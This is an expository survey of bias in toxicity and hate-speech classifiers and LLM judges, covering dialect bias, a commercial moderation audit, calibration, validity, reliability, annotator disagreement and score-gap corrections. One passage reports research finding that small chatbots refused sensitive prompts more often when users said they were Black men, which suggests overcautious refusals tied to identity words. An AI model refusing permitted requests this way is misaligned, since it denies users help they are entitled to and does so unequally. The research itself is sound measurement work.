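Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that markers of African American English correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets, and attributed this to annotators' insensitivity to differences in dialect. Classifiers trained on the data learned the same association. They were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English or if its author identified as African American. Sap and colleagues proposed telling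 annotators a tweet's dialect, or its author's likely race, before they rated it.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found a similar pattern with all five. But these comparisons used different tweets for each dialect, so if one collection contained more swearing or arguments, part of the gap could come from what people said rather than the dialect they said it in.

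Matched texts avoid this problem. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 35 short texts in both Standard American English and African American English, keeping the content the same. Between January and March 2026, 19 language models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered yes-or-no questions about them. Eighteen of the 19 were more likely to call a message toxic when it was in African American English, by an average of 9 percentage points. All 19 were more likely to find anger in it, by an average of 15 points, although the difference was statistically significant for only nine of them.

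The gaps for other qualities were much larger. Models were 77 points less likely to call the tone of the African American English version professional and 31 points less likely to call its author hireable. Some of the gap for professional tone may accurately reflect what employers conventionally expect, even if the convention is unfair. This doesn't justify the toxicity gap, because no usual definition of toxicity includes grammar. However, the toxicity result is based on only 20 pairs of messages, which Törnberg produced by applying documented features of the dialect, so the gap could be larger or smaller for messages people really write.

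In another experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in 211 short biographies. Eighteen models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the average difference was about one percentage point and was significant for just one model. On hiring, all 19 models slightly favoured people with Black names, the opposite of the effect of dialect. Törnberg suggests that companies have trained their models not to discriminate by name in hiring, a familiar problem that is easy to audit, but have done little about dialect. An auditor who tested only names might conclude that the models had no bias against Black applicants, or even favoured them.

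Chatbots may also react differently to a stated identity and to a dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two small language models more than 2,000 prompts about sensitive subjects. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man, but hardly ever when the instructions were in African American English. This is model bias, since it concerns the replies users get, but it fits the idea that safety training has made these models more likely to refuse prompts with words that name groups. The dialect prompt also began with "Yo", and its informal tone may explain some of the difference.

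Bias against a dialect can also spread from one system to another. Haq and Saldías cite evidence that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English from the text used to train language models. The dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. If a developer then uses one of the resulting models to label toxicity, the labels come from a model trained on very little African American English.

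### An audit of five commercial services

Most of these experiments used research classifiers or general-purpose language models. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues tested five services that companies sell or offer to websites: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They sent more than five million queries and examined eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Muslim, disabled and LGBTQ people, and women.

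The first experiment measured errors on four datasets. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Frames data contain much implied prejudice, while HateXplain and Jigsaw's Civil Comments are more explicit. About half of the texts in each were hateful or toxic. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of hateful or toxic texts that a service missed, and the second is the percentage of other texts it wrongly flagged.

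| | ToxiGen | Social Bias Frames | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52 / 7 | 25 / 13 | 20 / 44 | 8 / 8 |
| Google | 36 / 39 | 22 / 50 | 4 / 77 | 2 / 58 |
| Microsoft | 64 / 16 | 42 / 32 | 10 / 61 | 28 / 20 |
| OpenAI | 33 / 6 | 53 / 9 | 9 / 41 | 26 / 17 |
| Perspective | 75 / 1 | 55 / 22 | 21 / 42 | 21 / 3 |

Perspective missed 75% of the hateful ToxiGen texts but only 21% of the toxic Civil Comments, as one would expect if it recognises open hostility better than polite prejudice. The Civil Comments result makes Perspective look somewhat better than it is, because the dataset and the classifier come from the same company. The 33% miss rate reported for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. The paper also reports 70% accuracy there. Since half the texts are hateful and the false positive rate is 6%, that accuracy implies a miss rate of about 54%.

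The threshold accounts for some of Perspective's misses. Its AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, higher than Amazon's 0.79, so it ranked hateful texts above harmless ones fairly well. But it scored most of the hateful texts too low to flag, and a lower threshold would have caught more. The high rates of wrong flags on HateXplain also need careful interpretation, because some of the flagged posts may have been plain insults, which aren't hate speech but which a toxicity classifier is supposed to flag. The words that contributed most to Perspective's mistakes there included "loser" and "coward" as well as "gay".

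Errors also varied by group. Google's service did worst, and it flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. All the services tended to be most accurate on texts about women. Several often missed hatred of disabled people, and Microsoft's often missed hatred of Asian and Latino people. The team used pinned AUC to compare groups without a threshold, and acknowledged its limitations. The metric's main flaw matters less here because the team had balanced hateful and harmless texts within each group.

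In the second experiment, the team replaced terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight". They did this in 25,738 sentences based on Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. Terms for LGBTQ people raised every service's scores on both sets of sentences. The average difference was 0.24 for "gay" but only 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ". Terms for Latino people, by contrast, mostly got slightly lower scores than terms for white people. OpenAI's service was the least biased overall.

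Such associations may come from the training data. In HateXplain, annotators labelled 85% of the sentences containing neutral terms for marginalised groups as hate speech. A classifier trained on data like these would probably learn to treat the terms as a sign of abuse, as Jigsaw's first network did.

The first two experiments sometimes gave different results. Google's service wrongly flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, but swapping in the word "Muslim" had little effect on its scores. Hartmann and colleagues think related words, such as "Islam", may have caused the errors. A swap test can measure only the effect of the words on its list.

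In the third experiment, the team looked for the words behind each error. They masked different words in a misclassified text, sent the altered versions to the service, and calculated each word's average contribution to the score. Names of groups were among the main causes of wrong flags. For Google's service, they made up 26 of the 50 most influential words. Positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" often lowered the scores of hateful texts. Because the team analysed only errors, the results don't show how often the same words led to correct decisions.

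Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 wrong flags and 1,086 misses and sorted them by apparent cause. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 15% to 27% of the wrong flags for four of the services, but only 6% for Perspective, perhaps because of Jigsaw's earlier efforts to correct the problem. Counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9% of the wrong flags, and factual or descriptive statements for another 9% to 35%. Implied hatred was the most common cause of misses for most services. The two readers' agreement was moderate, at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They judged that 2% to 13% of the supposedly wrong flags were on texts that really were hateful.

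The team collected all of these data between March and August 2024. Perspective is about to close, and OpenAI has replaced the moderation model that the audit tested with one from September 2024. The percentages therefore apply to older versions, and anyone choosing a service now would have to repeat the tests.

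## Whether a score measures what its name says

The audit's error rates describe flags, but most tools also report the score itself. If a tool gives a text a bias score of 0.8, a developer could read the number in at least four ways:

- **Probability:** 80% of the texts with this score are biased.
- **Severity:** the text is strongly biased, more so than one that scores 0.4.
- **Share of people:** four readers in five would call the text biased.
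- **Share of opinions:** four-fifths of the opinions in the text are biased, which is what Mastra's formula calculates.

The probability that a text is biased, the severity of its bias, the share of readers who would object to it, and the share of its opinions that are biased can be very different numbers. "Asian people are good at maths" is biased under any definition that includes positive stereotypes, so its probability of being biased is close to 1, but its severity is low. Perhaps half of all readers would object to it. It contains only one opinion, so its share of biased opinions is 1.

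Researchers have interpreted Perspective's toxicity score in more than one of these ways. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) takes a score of 0.8 to mean that around 80% of users would judge the text toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test of language models, treats the score as the probability that a text is toxic.

Reading a score as the share of people who would call a comment toxic has some basis in how Jigsaw trained the model. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), three to ten raters judged each training comment, and a comment that six out of ten called toxic got the label 0.6. But a score of 0.5 from a model trained on such labels could mean either that readers would split evenly or that the model can't reliably classify a comment they would all agree on. A copy of Jigsaw's documentation on the website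 of ModsysML, a moderation tool, gives both explanations, saying that nine in ten people would consider a comment scored 0.9 toxic and that the model is uncertain about comments scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings of comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. It counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or worse. Comments with higher scores were more often toxic, but toxic comments didn't outnumber benign ones in any score range, even above 0.9. "Moderately toxic" is a stricter standard than plain "toxic", which may explain part of the gap between scores and ratings, but not why "holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83 when every rater found it not at all toxic.

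### Calibration and the base rate

A developer can read a bias score as a probability only if it is calibrated in the sense described earlier. For every value *v*,

P(text is biased | score = *v*) = *v*

To check this, an evaluator could take 1,000 texts that score about 0.8, see whether people label about 800 of them as biased, and repeat the test at other scores. If the numbers don't match, a developer can often correct the scores without retraining the model. One method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a single number chosen to improve the match. Another, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the share of texts with similar scores that people labeled as biased, without reversing the order of any two texts.

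*RealToxicityPrompts* bases its interpretation of Perspective's scores on Jigsaw's use of isotonic regression to calibrate them. But a score calibrated on one collection of texts may be badly wrong on another, and Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a collection that was half toxic.

To see how much this matters, suppose a bias score is perfectly calibrated on a collection in which half the texts are biased. Among texts that score 0.8, there are four biased ones for every unbiased one. Since the collection has equal numbers of both, a biased text is four times as likely as an unbiased one to get this score. Now suppose a website uses the same scorer, and only 1% of its texts are biased. It has 99 unbiased texts for each biased one, so the odds that a text scoring 0.8 is biased are 4 to 99. That is a probability of 4 ÷ 103, or about 4%. (The calculation assumes that biased texts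 score much the same in both places, and that unbiased ones do too.)

Flags lose their meaning in the same way. The next table shows results for a scorer with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate on three collections of 10,000 texts.

| | 50% biased | 1% biased | 0.29% biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased texts flagged | 4,000 of 5,000 | 80 of 100 | 23 of 29 |
| Unbiased texts flagged | 250 of 5,000 | 495 of 9,900 | 499 of 9,971 |
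| Share of flags that are right | 94% | 14% | 4% |

The last column is closest to conditions on a large platform. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. They then tested several classifiers on tweets from that day, and no threshold gave any of them both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, which answered yes or no, found much of the hate speech, but most of its flags were wrong.

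The scores were still useful for ranking tweets, which doesn't require a score to be defensible as a probability. When the team sorted tweets by the best classifier's score in each language, about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2%. Moderators who read the highest-scoring tweets first would therefore find far more hate speech than if they read at random.

### Content validity and convergent validity

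Calibration compares a score with labels, so it can't be used to check whether the labels are correct. A score perfectly calibrated to Jigsaw's labels would predict what Jigsaw's raters said, even where they departed from the published definition of toxicity. The broader question is *validity*, the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. Van der Wal and colleagues adapt several tests of validity from psychology to measures of model bias. The same tests suit tools that score the bias expressed in a text.

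*Content validity* requires a measure to cover every important part of the construct and nothing irrelevant. The Weights & Biases bias scorer lacks content validity as a measure of demographic prejudice in general, because it has no category for religion or disability. DeepEval's scorer lacks it too, because it also counts political bias, which is not demographic.

A measure can cover the right groups and still use the wrong formula. Bommasani and Liang give the example of an earlier measure of model bias. It used word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words, to calculate how strongly a word like "scientist" is associated with men and with women. It then added the two associations, although gender bias depends on the difference between them.

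| Association with "man" | Association with "woman" | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In this invented case, the sum makes the even-handed word look more biased than the lopsided one. Bommasani and Liang also compared the earlier measure with a century of US employment statistics for 104 professions. The earlier measure's gender scores tended to fall when the imbalance in employment rose (a correlation of −0.65), while their own measure's scores tended to rise with it (0.83). They call this a test of *predictive validity*, meaning whether a measure predicts something it ought to be related to. The comparison covers only about ten decades, so the exact correlations mean little, but a negative one still counts against the earlier measure.

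*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same construct. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* reports that Perspective's scores correlated at 0.85 with those of Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and at 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation service. The first figure is weaker evidence of validity than it looks. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify was trained on data released by Jigsaw, and classifiers trained on similar data would agree even if the labels in that data were wrong. OpenAI's service has no toxicity score, so the second figure compares Perspective's scores with the service's highest score in any category, which could be hate or violence rather than toxicity.

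Agreement with another measure supports a bias score only as far as that other measure is valid. Bommasani and Liang found no earlier measure of social bias that had passed enough tests to serve as a standard, so they compared their automatic word counts with people's reading of the same passages. The correlation was 0.90 across eight professions.

Tests of model bias often disagree even when they cover the same groups. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models with seven kinds of task. When GPT-5.4-mini had to decide which group should get authority or resources, it refused 23% of the questions, and every answer it gave matched the stereotype. When it completed sentences about the same groups, it refused 2%, and 57% of its answers were stereotypical. If both tasks measured a single trait, the results should be closer. Either stereotyping isn't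 a single trait, or one of the tasks partly measures something else, such as how a model behaves when it has to pick from a list.

### A test that separates bias from toxicity

*Divergent validity* means that a measure doesn't simply track something else. A bias score is most likely to be confused with toxicity or with sentiment, which is how positive or negative a text sounds.

Prejudiced comments are often rude, so even a perfect bias score would correlate somewhat with toxicity scores on ordinary comments. That correlation by itself can't show whether the bias score measures bias or toxicity. A better test uses equal numbers of texts from each of the four cells of the earlier grid, so that whether a text is toxic doesn't predict whether it is biased.

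An evaluator could write the texts in sets of four, keeping the subject and the group the same:

| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| **Expresses bias** | "Women are too bloody stupid to run a team." | "Women tend to be happier supporting a team than running one." |
| **Expresses no bias** | "Women run four of our nine teams. Learn to count, you idiot." | "Women run four of our nine teams." |

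All four mention women, so a scorer can't pass by reacting to the word. One group of readers should then rate the texts for bias and another group should rate them for toxicity, without seeing each other's answers. The evaluator drops any text that readers put in a different cell from its author, scores the rest, and averages the scores in each cell. Three invented scorers might produce these averages:

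| | Biased and toxic | Biased and polite | Unbiased and toxic | Unbiased and polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Scorer B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Scorer C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Scorer A gives biased texts an average of 0.85 and unbiased ones 0.15, a difference of 0.70. Its averages for toxic and polite texts differ by only 0.10. Scorer B's averages differ by 0.10 for bias and 0.70 for toxicity, so it measures toxicity despite its label. Scorer C gives a high score only when a text is both prejudiced and abusive, so it would miss most polite prejudice.

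The first and last columns are identical for all three scorers, so they would perform equally well on a test set made up only of hateful posts and ordinary harmless ones. The most informative comparison is between polite prejudice and rude text without prejudice. If scores vary little within each cell, the AUC for ranking the prejudiced text above the rude text will be near 1 for Scorer A, near 0 for Scorer B and about 0.5 for Scorer C.

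The same design works for sentiment. "Women are wonderfully patient, so they make the best nurses" sounds positive but expresses a stereotype, while "The fire destroyed the women's shelter" sounds negative and expresses none. If a scorer gives the second sentence a higher bias score than the first, it is probably responding to sentiment.

Two scores can also agree because the same tool produced them. An LLM judge that flags text readily may give high scores for both bias and toxicity. Van der Wal and colleagues recommend comparing measures that differ in method as well as in what they are meant to measure. An evaluator could have an LLM judge and a trained classifier each score the same texts for bias and for toxicity. The judge's bias scores should agree more closely with the classifier's bias scores than with the judge's own toxicity scores. If they don't, the judge's scores probably reflect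 its general scoring tendency more than the texts.

### Reliability

A measure is *reliable* if it gives about the same result whenever nothing relevant has changed. Reliability doesn't guarantee validity, since a program that returned 0.8 for every text would be reliable without measuring anything. But a score that changes at random can't be trusted for any single text.

The simplest check is to score the same text again and see whether the result changes. *Jagged Judges* reports that nine language models used as judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts when researchers repeated the question, added random characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments. The researchers chose texts that judges were likely to be unsure about, so the rate for ordinary text may be lower.

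Another check is to score two versions of a text that should be equivalent, such as an original and its translation. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found that Perspective gave German text much higher toxicity scores than text in other languages. A website that used the same threshold for German and English would on average moderate four times as many tweets in German as in their English translations. A researcher who compared German and British users by these scores would probably conclude that the German users are ruder.

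### Typing errors and LLM judges

Spelling can also affect a bias score, though it shouldn't. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called FABLE, built from 3,822 responses that a language model wrote to questions inviting a stereotype. In one question, two employees are working a double shift and one is exhausted by noon. The model has to say which one lacked stamina, given only their names.

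Four LLM judges classified each response as supporting the first person, the second or neither. Ryu and colleagues counted "neither" as neutral and support for either person as biased. They then added typing errors to about 30% of the words and ran the judges again.

| Judge | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral | All verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 | 10.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 | 4.0% |
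| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 1.7% |

The last column also includes verdicts that switched from one person to the other. Of Llama's original verdicts, 45% were biased, so a shortage of biased verdicts to overturn doesn't explain its imbalance. The errors raised the share of biased verdicts by about 6 percentage points for Llama and by less than 0.2 points for GPT-5.4. Someone who used Llama to compare an internet forum with an edited newspaper might therefore find more bias in the forum partly because its users type carelessly.

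Ryu and colleagues also combined typing errors with slang spellings and missing punctuation. With this combination, the two weaker judges' changes leaned further towards "biased", while GPT-5.4 made slightly more changes towards "neutral" than towards "biased", a difference small enough to be chance. Across the four judges, the combined errors produced the most new "biased" verdicts on questions about religion (102) and disability (101), and the fewest on gender (39). The researchers suggest that a judge has to understand a whole response to decide that it favours nobody, but can pick a side from a fragment that is still readable. That would fit the results, though they didn't test it directly.

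The flip rate, the share of verdicts that changed, measures stability, not accuracy. Nobody checked whether the original verdicts were right, so a change could in principle correct a mistake. Nobody confirmed that readers would take the garbled responses to mean the same thing as the originals, either.

The flip rate also doesn't show that the judges saw more prejudice. They had to decide which person a response supported, not whether it was prejudiced, and choosing either person counted as biased, even if the choice went against the stereotype. For questions about disability or age, the names don't indicate which person the stereotype would fit. A judge might have matched a misspelt name to the wrong person. FABLE is good evidence that typing errors make weaker judges see a response as taking sides, but much poorer evidence of how they would score an openly prejudiced comment or a harmless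 one.

### What went wrong with Perspective

Perspective had several of these problems. In their review of 241 papers, Hartmann and colleagues argue that it was never fit for the central role researchers gave it. Besides the mismatch between its definition and its labels, and the assumed even split, it scored only the first 501 characters of a text. The documentation didn't mention this limit, so users had no warning that abuse past that point didn't affect the score.

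The score wasn't stable over time either. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users version numbers or a list of changes. When researchers rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a public ranking. A company that compared its new model's score with an old published figure could have reported progress that came from an update to Perspective.

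Jigsaw had good reason to retrain, because slurs and coded language change. The later labels may even have been more accurate. But researchers couldn't keep using the old version, and often didn't know there was a new one.

Some researchers also used Perspective to label training data and then to grade the models trained on it. This makes convergent validity appear high because the models learned to reproduce Perspective's labels. If Perspective wrongly rates a dialect as toxic, a model that learns the same mistake gets a better grade than one that doesn't.

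After Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, nobody will be able to repeat a measurement made with it. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to compare a new classifier with those scores, but they won't be able to get Perspective scores for new texts. The group wants any successor to have fixed versions that researchers can cite and a score that reflects how much people agree.

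They qualify their criticism by noting that Jigsaw's models were easier to criticize because it published training data, descriptions of the models and tests of their bias. Companies that publish less attract less criticism, but that doesn't make their classifiers better. In Tonneau and colleagues' test on real tweets, Jigsaw's Perspective did badly but still better than the open-source classifiers.

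### When annotators disagree

Nearly all tests of calibration and validity rely on human labels, and people often disagree about what is toxic or biased. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. The same score could therefore be well calibrated for one panel of annotators and too low for another. Labelling a dataset with a single language model, as was done for Celadon's, leaves this disagreement unrecorded but doesn't resolve it.

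The percentage of labels on which annotators agree can be misleading. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 texts as biased. They agree on 5 of these and also agree that 85 texts are unbiased, so they agree on 90%. But two people who each marked 10 texts at random would agree 82% of the time, because most texts would be unmarked by both. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

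A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure that works for any number of annotators. It can also count a disagreement between "mild" and "moderate" as smaller than one between "mild" and "severe".

Judgements of cyberbullying, like judgements of bias, depend on context and intent. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people disagree about cyberbullying. Five workers rated each of 106,618 Instagram comments as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. Alpha was 0.32. Among the 9,553 comments that at least three workers considered cyberbullying and for which one level of severity got more votes than any other, only 4.1% received the same rating from all five workers. This figure leaves out the many comments that most workers considered harmless, so it doesn't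 apply to online comments in general.

Annotators' disagreement also tends to concentrate on particular distinctions. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that 42.6% of the disagreement in HateXplain was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, a distinction close to the one between expressed bias and toxicity.

Most datasets settle disagreements by majority vote, so a comment that three annotators call moderate and two call severe gets the same label as one that all five call moderate. Moderators need a single decision, and the vote can filter out labels from annotators who were careless or misread the instructions. But it also discards the dissenting label when it comes from the only annotator who belongs to the group in question and recognises a coded insult.

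Majority-vote labels can also make a good score look badly calibrated. Suppose three out of five annotators consider each of 100 texts biased, and a scorer gives each text 0.6. That score exactly matches the share of annotators who consider the text biased. But a majority vote labels all 100 texts biased, so a standard calibration check against those labels would show the scorer to be severely underconfident.

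The alternative is to keep the whole distribution of labels, such as 60% moderate and 40% severe, and train or adjust a model to predict it. Bisharat and colleagues found that adjusting the outputs of a model trained on majority labels brought most of the benefit, and retraining it on the distributions added only a little. On an irony dataset that recorded annotators' gender, predicting the distribution matched both men's and women's judgements better. It didn't narrow the gap in accuracy between the two groups, because the model still gave one prediction per comment for everyone.

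Training a model on individual annotators' labels preserves their disagreement but doesn't settle who is right. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports that models trained this way were less confident in their mistakes at the boundary between hateful and offensive posts, with average confidence falling from 0.71 to 0.50, but were no more accurate there. This is unsurprising, since the annotators dispute the correct answer in those cases.

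Dataset makers should still keep the individual labels, because nobody can recover them from a majority label. Individual labels also let users apply different standards. A children's website might remove a text if one annotator in five considers it prejudiced, while a historical archive might add a warning only if four in five do.

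## Using classifier scores to compare how a language model treats groups

Researchers also use toxicity and bias scores to look for bias in language models. They have a model write about different groups, score the text, and take a difference in scores as evidence that the model treats the groups differently. The scores depend on the classifier as well as the model, so a biased classifier can make a fair model look biased or a biased model look fair.

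### From matched prompts to a gap in scores

The method has four steps:

1. Write prompts that are identical except for the group they name, such as "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as".
2. Have the model continue each prompt many times, because its continuations vary.
3. Score every continuation with the same classifier.
4. Compare the groups' average scores, or the share of each group's continuations that the classifier flags.

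In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) used this method on GPT-2 and a model from Google. They wrote five templates about jobs and five about reputation, such as "was known for", and filled them with six groups: women, men, Black people, White people, gay people and straight people. For each model, they collected 500 continuations per group for each kind of template. One GPT-2 continuation described "the Black man" as a pimp, while another described "the White man" as a police officer, a judge and the president. A single pair like this is weak evidence of bias, because another pair could show the opposite.

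Sicilia and Alikhani (2023), in *Learning to Generate Equitable Text in Dialogue from Biased Training Data*, call equality between the averages *score parity*. In its simplest form, it requires that

E[s(D) | A = 0] = E[s(D) | A = 1]

D is the text the model generates, s is its score from 0 to 1, A records whether the prompt concerns the group, and E means the average. If texts generated from prompts about Muslims have an average toxicity score of 0.12 and other texts average 0.08, the parity gap is 0.04. The formula resembles demographic parity, which tests a classifier on given texts. Score parity instead uses a given classifier to test the model that wrote the texts.

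Two groups can have the same average score but different flag rates. Suppose 100 continuations about one group all score 0.1, while of 100 about another group, 90 score 0 and 10 score 1. Both averages are 0.1, but at a threshold of 0.5 the flag rates are 0% and 10%. Flag rates are the better comparison for an evaluator who worries about occasional abuse.

Gallegos and colleagues describe another measure, the probability that at least one of 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. If 5% of continuations about one group and 10% about another reach that score, this measure gives about 72% and 93% (assuming the continuations are independent), which makes a twofold difference look much smaller.

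### Regard and sentiment

Some studies compare sentiment instead of toxicity. Sheng and colleagues found that two popular sentiment tools gave a neutral rating to "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years," where XYZ stands for any group. They proposed measuring *regard*, or how positively or negatively a text portrays the group it mentions. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard for XYZ. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard.

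Annotators labelled texts for sentiment and regard without seeing which group each text was about. In the 302 texts that the team kept, the two labels had a correlation of 0.95 when the subject was reputation but only 0.70 when it was jobs. Descriptions of jobs contain few emotional words, even when people look down on the job. Sentiment is therefore a reasonable substitute for regard on some subjects but a poor one on others.

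The team trained a regard classifier on 212 of these texts. It was just under 80% accurate on a test set of only 30 texts. *ROBBIE* (2023), a comparison of bias tests, reports 84% accuracy for a later version. According to the classifier, GPT-2 wrote more negatively about men than women when the subject was reputation, and more negatively about women when it was jobs, so a study with only one kind of template would have found only one of these differences.

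*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) still uses the regard classifier, alongside sentiment and toxicity scorers. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that results are broadly comparable between studies because there is only one regard classifier and it doesn't change, but that the results become less valid as the texts differ more from those the classifier was made for.

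Regard also differs from expressed bias, because a positive stereotype, such as the claim that Asian people are good at maths, would probably get a positive regard score.

### Three scores on the same texts

*BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) used measures of toxicity, sentiment and regard side by side. Three language models completed the openings of 23,679 Wikipedia sentences about 43 groups, including professions, races, religions and political ideologies, and the paper compared their completions with Wikipedia's own endings.

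The scores for gender conflicted. Across all the sources, 6.9% of texts about men had negative sentiment, compared with 4.7% of texts about women, which suggests a bias against men. But in every source, texts about men had positive regard more often than texts about women, and GPT-2's texts about women had negative regard more often than its texts about men. The table shows three of the six sources. CTRL is a language model that can imitate different kinds of writing.

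| | Positive regard, men | Positive regard, women | Negative regard, men | Negative regard, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 37.8% | 31.1% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-2 | 21.8% | 18.6% | 27.9% | 33.0% |
| CTRL, opinion posts | 26.5% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 8.5% |

BOLD's prompts aren't matched, because they come from articles about different people, so some of the gap may come from the prompts. For comparison, the Wikipedia row shows a gap in positive regard of 6.7 points in the original text. The gap is 10.3 points for CTRL and 3.2 points for GPT-2.

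The toxicity classifier flagged fewer than 0.5% of the texts, so using it alone would have left very little to compare. Language models seldom write abusive text when continuing openings from an encyclopedia. The classifier also found only 67% of the toxic texts in a check against human labels.

Before scoring, Dhamala and colleagues replaced people's names with "Person" and the names of professions, religions and ideologies with "XYZ", so that the names couldn't affect the scores. This is a sensible precaution against classifier bias, but it can hide a stereotype, because a sentence like "XYZ people are good at maths" reads as an ordinary compliment.

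### How the scorer's errors enter the result

Let *p* be the true share of a model's continuations about a group that express bias. The scorer flags some of them correctly, at its true positive rate (TPR, another name for recall), and flags some of the others by mistake, at its false positive rate (FPR). So

observed flag rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

The next table applies this to 1,000 continuations about each of two groups. The model treats the groups identically, but the scorer's false positive rate is 2% for Group A and 10% for Group B.

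| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Biased continuations | 50 | 50 |
| Biased continuations flagged (TPR 80%) | 40 | 40 |
| Unbiased continuations | 950 | 950 |
| Unbiased continuations flagged | 19 | 95 |
| Observed flag rate | 5.9% | 13.5% |

The classifier alone creates the 7.6-point gap. A classifier that scores text too high for mentioning an identity term, as Jigsaw's did with "gay", can easily have false positive rates this unequal.

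A scorer's errors can also hide a real gap between groups. Suppose 10% of continuations about Group A and 5% of those about Group B are biased, but the scorer detects only 40% of the biased continuations about Group A and 80% of those about Group B. If its false positive rate is 2% for both groups, it flags 5.8% of all continuations about Group A and 5.9% of those about Group B.

Wang and Song found unequal misses of this kind in current models, using hateful sentences that were identical except for the group. Hy4 Preview's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than for the other groups on average, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points higher. The models' explanations often described a statement about women as personal dislike but the same statement about another group as an attack on that group. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic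 didn't close the gap.

When bias is rare, unequal false positive rates distort a comparison between groups far more than unequal miss rates. If 5% of texts are biased, raising the miss rate by 8.3 points lowers the flag rate by only 0.4 points, because it affects only the biased texts. Raising the false positive rate by the same amount increases the flag rate by 7.9 points, because it affects the other 95%.

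A classifier with the same error rates for both groups can still give the wrong gap between them. Yeste and Rosso (2026) explain why in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, where the classifiers count appeals to values such as security in news and party manifestos. When error rates are equal, the observed gap is on average the true gap multiplied by the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate (TPR − FPR). In their example, a classifier finds half of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so true rates of 14% and 6% appear as 11.3% and 7.7%, and the gap shrinks from 8 points to 3.6.

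### Correcting the flag rate

If the error rates are known, the equation can be solved for *p*:

1. Multiply out the brackets: observed = *p* × TPR + FPR − *p* × FPR.
2. Subtract FPR from both sides: observed − FPR = *p* × (TPR − FPR).
3. Divide: *p* = (observed − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

For Group A in the table, this gives (5.9 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2) = 5%. For Group B, it gives (13.5 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) = 5%, so the false gap disappears.

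Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, trace it to a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to LLM judges.

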